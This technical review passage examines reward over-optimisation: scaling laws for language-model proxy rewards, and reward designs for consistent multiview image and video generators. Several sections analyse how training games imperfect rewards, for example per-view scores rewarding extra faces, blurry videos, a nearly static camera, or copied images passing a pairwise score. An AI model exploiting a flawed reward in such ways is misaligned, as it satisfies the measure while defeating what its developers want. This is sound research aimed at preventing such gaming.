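*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* is the standard study of this question, though it dates from 2022 and concerns language models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, optimised answers against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

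They measured the amount of optimisation as $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the square root of the divergence from the starting model. The gold score rose and then fell, and two formulas described it well, one for keeping the best of $n$ answers and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best of }n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. Under the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it returns to that level at about 2.7 times the peak's distance, or 7.4 times its divergence. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

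A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. It affected the gold score like early stopping, although the researchers caution that this could depend heavily on their settings. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more comparisons generally helped. Retraining the proxy on fresh labels should also help. Under simplifying assumptions, retraining it $k$ times adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score.

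All these improvements address misjudgement of individual answers. The gold model and its proxies each scored one answer at a time, so the gold model's scores couldn't reflect any relation between answers that the proxies missed. The researchers acknowledge that their setup doesn't capture a mismatch between the labels and what people want. For sets of images, the mismatch is that the labels omit relations between images, and the study gives no reason to think that a larger PickScore would reduce it.

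*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimisation formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn directly from preferred and rejected answers, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The rise and fall therefore doesn't depend on a separate reward model, which suggests that switching to Diffusion-DPO wouldn't by itself avoid over-optimisation.

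The second extension concerns the amount of preference data, which the 2022 study had varied without finding a clean rule. Aouad and colleagues prove that with $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the expected gain in true quality can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Up to a point, further optimisation pays. Beyond it, the data can't support any more improvement, and continuing risks over-optimisation. In their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation.

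Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the ceiling slowly. HPSv3's 1.17 million comparisons are about twice as many as PickScore's, and if the formula carried over to images, doubling the data would raise the ceiling by only a few percent. The proof also treats any answer that appears in no comparison as average, since the data contain no information about it. By the same reasoning, no number of comparisons between single images can support a gain in agreement unless agreement happens to correlate with picture quality.

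### Different damage at the same score

Over-optimisation can make a single-image generator's pictures look alike. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), whose first author also led the multiview experiments, trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on an aesthetic score with several methods. It then compared pictures made with the same random seed by models that had all reached a score of about 7. Two standard methods, one based on policy gradients and one on backpropagation, gave many pictures the same style, background and sunlight. They were also worse at getting the number, color or location right on new prompts such as "Four wolves in the park". The paper's own method kept more of both variety and prompt content. Updating the policy-gradient model more often made it learn faster but worsened these problems.

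Lee and colleagues quantified a similar comparison with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used ImageReward, which they didn't train on, to assess how well pictures match their prompts. The last column gives the average visual difference between pictures. DAV is their own method.

| Training | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Visual difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
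| DDPO (policy gradient) | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| DRaFT (backpropagation) | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| DAV with KL penalty | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 |

DAV reached the highest aesthetic score without losing prompt content, while DRaFT scored lower and lost most of that content. DRaFT's ImageReward varied widely across its three runs (standard deviation 0.64), so the exact size of the gap between the two methods is uncertain. All four trained models lost some variety.

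Kang and colleagues found an even larger gap when they limited how often they could query the true aesthetic score during training. Their method and a backpropagation method called SEIKO ended with similar aesthetic scores, 7.87 and 7.80, but ImageReward was 1.14 for theirs and −1.69 for SEIKO. Both methods used a KL penalty, so the presence of a penalty doesn't determine how much damage training does.

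These results support the sceptic's prediction about tuning, at least for single images. They also bear on the omitted-attribute theorem. The aesthetic score is computed without the prompt, so prompt content is an omitted attribute, yet DAV preserved it while raising the score more than rival methods did. An omitted attribute therefore doesn't have to get worse over the range of scores tested.

Prompt content is easier to restore than agreement between views. A score that takes both the prompt and the picture, as PickScore does, can account for prompt content, but it would have to take a second picture to measure agreement.

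### Has anyone measured the curve for a set?

Kang and colleagues plot the visual difference between samples against the score during training, for both the aesthetic score and HPSv2. The plots show how much variety each method has left at a given score, but they don't give a formula that predicts the loss of variety from the divergence.

The closest evidence on agreement between views is Zhang and colleagues' graph of HyperScore against PickScore and HPSv2. The graph doesn't plot divergence from the base model, and HyperScore is an uncertain measure of agreement. The curve in *Diffusion-DRF* for a video model trained on PickScore has a similar limitation, because its overall grade combines motion with many other qualities.

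The curve for consistency needn't resemble the one for language models. In the two-view example, ideal training gives these values at increasing distances from the base model:

| Distance $d$ | Mean score per view | Consistent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.525 | 95% |
| 0.21 | 0.56 | 87.5% |
| 0.93 | 0.76 | 49% |
| 1.52 | 0.94 | 11% |

Consistency falls from the start of training, with no early rise. A user who values both attractive pictures and consistency might still see an overall improvement at first, then a decline. Researchers could find out which pattern a real generator follows by saving a multiview model at many points during training on PickScore, then counting extra faces and running a reconstruction test on each saved version. Repeating this with several training methods would show whether consistency, like prompt content, can survive an increase in a score that doesn't measure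 it.

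## How can image quality be raised without losing consistency?

The best-tested approach is to keep the per-view score and add a joint score. Zhang and colleagues combined PickScore and HyperScore in two ways, as a weighted sum and as a constraint, and each produced a model that beat the base model on both scores. The constraint did better than the best weighted sum, but the difference could be mostly due to chance. Other projects base their joint scores on human rankings of whole sets, 3D reconstruction, or comparisons between pairs of images. Several also keep the generator close to good examples during training.

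### Three ways to use HyperScore

The simplest option is to train on HyperScore alone. Another is to train on a weighted sum, which adds $w$ times HyperScore to each view's PickScore. A third is to raise PickScore under a constraint meant to keep the average HyperScore above a threshold. The table shows how the resulting models did on the 160 MATE-3D prompts after 70 epochs of training each.

| Training | HyperScore (overall) | PickScore |
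|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.67 | 0.204 |
| HyperScore alone | 6.95 | 0.205 |
| PickScore + 0.5 × HyperScore | 6.83 | 0.217 |
| PickScore + 1.0 × HyperScore | 6.68 | 0.215 |
| PickScore with HyperScore constraint | 7.04 | 0.217 |

Training on HyperScore alone barely improved the individual pictures. Zhang and colleagues explain that a single grade for the whole set gives no guidance about particular views. If five pictures of a fox are sharp and the sixth is blurry, all six receive the same grade, and the model has to learn by trial and error which to change. PickScore instead grades each picture separately.

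The constraint and the weight of 0.5 reached the same PickScore and had nearly equal scores on HPSv2 (0.268 and 0.270) and ImageReward (0.180 and 0.183). The case for the constraint therefore depends on its HyperScore, which was 0.21 higher. These are single runs, which may differ by about 0.15 by chance.

The constraint's lead over HyperScore alone is smaller still and depends on training length. In the May 2025 preprint, the model trained on HyperScore alone had a HyperScore of 7.33, well above the 7.04 of the model trained with the constraint. The preprint lists 190 epochs for HyperScore alone and 70 for the constraint, which probably explains the reversal. So the constraint looks at least as good after equal training. Training on HyperScore alone for longer can give a higher HyperScore, but PickScore reached only 0.210 even with the longer training.

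All these comparisons use HyperScore both as a reward and as the test of consistency, although it is a doubtful measure of agreement between views. In the example Zhang and colleagues print, the constrained model avoids the multi-face problem, but they don't count extra faces or run a reconstruction test. The table shows only that PickScore can rise without a fall in HyperScore.

Training took modest compute, with each 70-epoch run lasting about a day on four consumer graphics cards (RTX 4090s). The zigzag sampling, which gives the model better sets to learn from, needs two extra passes through the network for each set, but only during training. With four steps, the finished model scored 6.92 on HyperScore and 0.216 on PickScore, better than the base model with eight.

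### Why the weight is hard to choose

The example of an animal drawn from the front and from behind shows what a joint score changes. Two-faced pairs had a summed score of 2, correct pairs had 1, and 5% of the base model's pairs had two faces. Suppose a joint score now adds $w$ points to every correct pair. Suppose also that half the pairs are sharp, that sharpness adds one point to the sum, and that it has nothing to do with faces. Ideal training at $\lambda=5$ then gives these results:

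| Weight $w$ | Two-faced pairs | Mean per-view score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5% | 0.78 |
| 0 | 89% | 1.44 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 1.19 |
| 1 | 5% | 1.02 |
| 1.5 | 0.4% | 1.00 |

At every weight, 99% of the pairs become sharp, and with $w=1$ the pairs also stay as consistent as before. The mean score is lower than with $w=0$, but the difference comes from points given for unwanted extra faces. A lower per-view score can therefore be a sign that the joint score is working.

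The right weight depends on how many points an extra face adds to the per-view score, which is hard to know in advance. At half the right weight, the share of two-faced pairs still rises nearly eightfold. Finding a good weight by trial takes a separate training run for each candidate, as it did for Zhang and colleagues.

With a constraint, the developer sets a target instead of searching for a weight. If the developer requires 95% of pairs to be correct, the ideal solution is the row with $w=1$, and nobody has to know that weight beforehand. More generally, under ideal training with a KL penalty, the best model under a constraint is also the best model for some weighted sum, provided the model can do better than the threshold. This is because average scores are linear in the model's probabilities and the penalty is convex. A constraint therefore can't reach a combination of scores that no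 weighted sum can reach. But it can find a suitable weight in one run and adjust it as training proceeds, which may help a real network.

### How the constraint works

Zhang and colleagues set the problem up as

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_v R(x_0^v,c)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\big[R_{\text{mv}}(\{x_0^v\},c)\big]\ge\tau$$

where $R$ is PickScore or HPSv2, $R_{\text{mv}}$ is HyperScore's overall grade and $\tau$ is the threshold. To solve it, they introduce a multiplier $\kappa$, which is a weight on HyperScore that adjusts itself. Each view's reward becomes

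$$\frac{R(x_0^v,c)+\kappa\,R_{\text{mv}}(\{x_0^v\},c)}{1+\kappa}$$

with both scores rescaled so that they vary equally. The division keeps the reward from growing as $\kappa$ grows. At $\kappa=0$, where training starts, the views are rewarded for PickScore alone. At $\kappa=1$ the two scores count equally.

In each round the model generates its ordinary and zigzag sets for a batch of prompts. The algorithm averages their HyperScore grades to get $\bar R_{\text{mv}}$, moves the threshold slightly towards that average, and then adjusts the multiplier:

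$$\tau\leftarrow 0.99\,\tau+0.01\,\bar R_{\text{mv}},\qquad \kappa\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \kappa+\alpha\,(\tau-\bar R_{\text{mv}})\big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is 0.1 if the average is below the threshold and 0.01 otherwise, and $\kappa$ can't go above 5.

Suppose the threshold is 7.50, the multiplier is 0.30 and the latest batch averages 7.10. The threshold moves to 7.496, which leaves a shortfall of 0.396. The multiplier rises by 0.0396, to 0.340, and HyperScore's share of the reward goes from 23% to 25%. If the next batch averages 7.90, the threshold returns to 7.50 and the surplus is 0.40. The multiplier falls by only 0.004, to 0.336. Undoing one shortfall would take about ten surpluses of the same size.

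Zhang and colleagues chose unequal steps so that training would respond quickly to a loss of consistency without swinging back and forth. In their training curves, a constant step of 0.01 reacted too slowly and one of 0.1 overshot.

The inequality also makes the multiplier rise when a model's HyperScore merely stays level, because the multiplier stops climbing only when the surpluses add up to ten times the shortfalls. Suppose the true average never changes, but individual batches score about 0.2 above or below it, equally often. The multiplier then gains 0.009 per round on average. Over the 700 rounds in 70 epochs that would add 6.3, enough to reach the limit of 5, at which HyperScore makes up 83% of the reward. This version of the constraint therefore pushes HyperScore upwards instead of only keeping it from falling, which may be why the constrained model ended above the base model.

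The multiplier depends on raw HyperScore grades. The preprint's pseudocode averages the grades before rescaling them, but the pseudocode in the later version of the paper rescales them first. If implemented as written, the later version would keep the average near zero and the multiplier would hardly change, so the new order is presumably a mistake.

### A threshold that follows the model

Zhang and colleagues also tried simpler, fixed thresholds of 7.5, roughly the base model's level on the training prompts, and 9.0, roughly the level reached by training on HyperScore alone. They report that the low threshold didn't enforce the constraint consistently throughout training, and the high one held back the per-view scores. The moving threshold, which they call a self-paced curriculum, starts at the average of the first batch and then follows a running average of later ones, with a memory of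 about 100 rounds.

The threshold is a running average of past grades, so it trails behind what the model can do, although the paper describes it as staying slightly ahead. While HyperScore is rising, the threshold is below the current grade and easy to meet. If HyperScore starts falling, the current grade drops below the threshold and the multiplier grows. The pressure to keep improving comes from the unequal steps.

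The threshold follows the model's own record, so it sets no absolute floor. Suppose HyperScore dropped from 7.5 to 6.5 and stayed there. The threshold would fall to 6.87 after 100 rounds and to 6.55 after 300, at which point the worse model would almost satisfy the constraint. The multiplier offers some protection, since it would reach its limit within about 70 rounds of such a drop and come down very slowly. Training would then concentrate on HyperScore and would probably recover some of the drop. If it didn't, the lower level would become the new standard.

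A threshold fixed at the base model's level would better suit a developer who only wants views to stay at least as consistent as before, even though it does not push HyperScore any higher. A compromise would be to let the threshold rise with the model but never fall below its starting value, though none of the published runs used such a threshold.

The threshold also applies to an average over many sets. Nine sets graded 7.5 and one graded 2.5 average 7.0, so a threshold of 7.0 would allow one very poor set in ten. Limiting the share of sets below some grade would address this.

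The overall grade can also rise while a specific grade falls. One variant kept the constraint on the overall grade but used an ordinary policy gradient on a single zigzag set per prompt, whereas the main method compares two sets. Its overall grade was 6.86, above the base model's 6.67, but the paper lists its geometry grade as 6.25, far below the base model's 6.97. If the geometry figure is right, the constraint failed to prevent the kind of damage it was meant to prevent. The figure may well be a misprint, because no other row in the paper has an overall grade higher than all three specific grades. Either way, constraining the geometry grade itself would have guarded against such a decline.

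### A preference score for sets of views

Wang and colleagues trained MVReward on people's rankings of generated view sets. Its inputs are the picture the generator started from, six generated views and six normal maps (images whose colors encode which way each part of a surface faces). It also encodes each view's position in the set, so unlike HyperScore, it can respond when a fox's front and back views are swapped.

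Collecting the data took the most effort. Four generators each made two sets of images for each of 1,200 starting pictures, and 20 annotators ranked four or five sets at a time. This produced about 16,000 comparisons, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands used to train PickScore. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the score needs more training data.

They then used MVReward to train two of the generators. Their method adds noise to the true views of a 3D object, has the generator estimate the clean views in one step, and passes the gradient of MVReward back through that estimate. When they simply added this reward to the ordinary denoising loss, the results strayed from the starting picture, so they gave the denoising loss a large weight. This kept the generator learning from the true views, which are consistent with one another.

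| Generator | MVReward, before and after | Share of people's first choices, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder3D | 1.016 → 1.389 | 9.3% → 13.7% |
| Era3D | 1.506 → 1.676 | 25.3% → 29.0% |

Further training on the denoising loss alone, for the same number of iterations, left MVReward almost unchanged (1.018 and 1.503), so the rise in MVReward came from training with the reward. Six new annotators chose their favorites from the outputs of seven models, including both versions of each generator, and noticed some improvement.

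It is less clear that the views agreed better with each other. On a set of scanned household objects, the distance between generated and true views hardly changed, from 0.141 to 0.142 for Wonder3D and from 0.126 to 0.124 for Era3D. People may have preferred the new sets for their texture or shape. The experiment also had no run with a per-image score, so we can't tell how much of the improvement required a joint score.

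A generator could score well on MVReward without being consistent if people's rankings depended more on attractive surfaces than on agreement between views. Richer fur might then outweigh a collar that changes color. Adding deliberately spoiled sets to the training data could make the score stricter. Wang and colleagues did this for a different fault, swapping the color images with the normal maps. Without these examples, the score's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 74.8%, a larger drop than from removing the attention between views. Sets in which one view comes from another object would train the score to recognize disagreement in the same way, without annotators.

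### Checking a video against a 3D scene

Narnhofer and colleagues avoid human rankings for the joint part of their reward. They start with a video generator that produces a compressed representation of a video and then decodes it into frames. They attach a second decoder that turns the same representation into a 3D scene. If the frames show one solid scene, renderings of the decoded 3D scene should match them.

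The second decoder is the back part of an existing 3D reconstruction network. To find where to cut the network, they run sample videos through both systems and look for the layer $k$ whose activations $A_k$ a linear map $M$ can best predict from the compressed representations $B$:

$$\min_{M}\ \|BM-A_k\|^2$$

They discard everything before the best layer, connect the rest through the linear map, and train the joined network to reproduce the original network's output. With the generator Wan and the reconstruction network VGGT, the joined system estimated 3D points and camera positions about as accurately as VGGT itself.

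The reward includes CLIP and HPSv2 scores for single images and a joint score that penalizes the difference between each frame and the rendering from the same camera position. The joint score resembles the reconstruction test in *Carve3D*, except that the camera positions aren't known in advance and come from the reconstruction network.

The matching part has to be used with the per-image scores, because on its own it made the images blurry. A blurred video is easy for the 3D scene to reproduce, and HPSv2 presumably penalizes blur. The per-image score thus keeps the model from gaming the joint score, which is the reverse of how the two scores were related in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

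In a user study with 28 participants, the full system ranked first for visual quality in more than 87% of cases against four other systems. Those systems use different generators, so the result is only weak evidence of the reward's effect. Training with the reward requires passing gradients back through the denoising steps and both decoders. To keep training stable and limit the computation, Narnhofer and colleagues block some of the gradient paths, use fewer denoising steps than in normal generation, and train on a random subset of those steps.

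The system could also score well by barely moving the camera. Nearly identical frames are easy to match, even if the scene is flat, and neither CLIP nor HPSv2 penalizes the lack of movement. The matching part doesn't measure whether the camera traveled as far as it should have, because the reconstruction network estimates the camera positions from the video itself. Continued training on real footage of scenes from many positions discourages this shortcut, much as the denoising loss does for MVReward.

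### Geometric rewards with an anchor image

RL3DEdit, the system in *Edit in 2D, Verify in 3D*, edits several views of an existing scene at once, for example by turning a person into the Hulk in all of them. Its reward combines VGGT's confidence in each pixel's depth and in its 3D position, the match between inferred and intended camera movements, and similarity to an anchor image. The reward does not include a learned preference score.

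The anchors come from the original image editor, FLUX-Kontext, which edits every view separately before training. These edits are inconsistent with each other, but more than 98% of them are good enough to use. During training, the system picks one view at random and compares the new edit of that view with the stored one. It then replaces the new edit with the stored one before VGGT processes the set of views.

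This substitution connects quality with consistency, because the other views can earn a high confidence only by agreeing with a picture of known quality. Smooth, featureless views might agree with each other, but they would clash with a detailed anchor. Choosing the view at random also matters, since an editor that was always checked on the front view could neglect the rest. However, all the outputs in a group that GRPO compares get the same anchor, so none has an easier test.

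The camera reward, which guards against repeated views, is $e^{-E}$, where $E$ is the average error in the camera's movement between neighboring views. A rotation that is wrong by an angle $\phi$ has an error of $4(1-\cos\phi)$. Suppose six views of a fox should be 60 degrees apart, but the second repeats the front. If VGGT infers that both pictures were taken from the front, it will estimate the first two rotations as 0 and 120 degrees instead of 60 each. Each of these errors contributes 2, so the average over the five neighboring pairs is 0.8 and the reward falls from 1 to 0.45. Any error in the camera's position would lower it further. An unusual head could still cause VGGT to estimate the angles incorrectly.

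The anchor preserves quality more than it raises it. An edit gets the highest reward when it matches what the original editor would have produced for that view, so the method can't improve images much beyond that editor's level. This suits cases where individual images are already good but inconsistent with each other. The trained editor kept the original's abilities on a test of ordinary single-image editing. The system also has a KL penalty, which Zhang and colleagues' method lacks.

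Training needed only about 5% as much data as a rival method that learns from about 25,000 examples of consistent edits. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the editor already does sometimes. *Edit in 2D, Verify in 3D* points out that an editor that treats each view separately would almost never produce a consistent set by chance, so training would have no successes to reward. FLUX-Kontext and multiview models can process several images together, with attention between them. Reinforcement learning can't make six independent runs of a single-image generator consistent, whatever joint score it uses.

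### Comparing images in pairs

Some sets of images have no common 3D object to reconstruct. The pages of a picture book should show the same character in different places, and a series of posters may share only a style. *PaCo-RL*, from December 2025, uses pairwise consistency rewards for such sets. A pairwise score measures how well two images belong together, and the reward for a set can combine the scores of its pairs.

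Even a perfect per-image score can't account for whether images match, but scoring two images together is enough to fix this. In the example of the gray and red foxes, the per-image scores added up to 1.6 for the best mismatched pair and 1.5 for the best matching pair. A pairwise score that adds more than 0.1 points for any match ranks the matching pair first.

The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of images. Six images form 15 pairs, and a book of ten pages forms 45. Comparing only neighboring pages would cut the 45 to nine but would allow gradual drift. The fox's fur could become slightly redder on every page without any two neighbors looking different, until the last fox no longer resembled the first. Comparing every page with one reference picture also takes nine comparisons and prevents this drift, although a detail that the reference doesn't show, such as the tip of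 the tail, could still vary.

The obvious way to game a pairwise score is to copy an image, because an exact copy is the closest possible match. A bonus for variety would discourage copies, but it could also reward changes to the character. In a picture book, per-image scores discourage copying. If one page asks for a fox swimming and another for a fox asleep, a copy of the first picture will score badly against the second prompt. Six views of a fox usually share a single prompt, so PickScore won't penalize copies unless each view's prompt also states the camera position.
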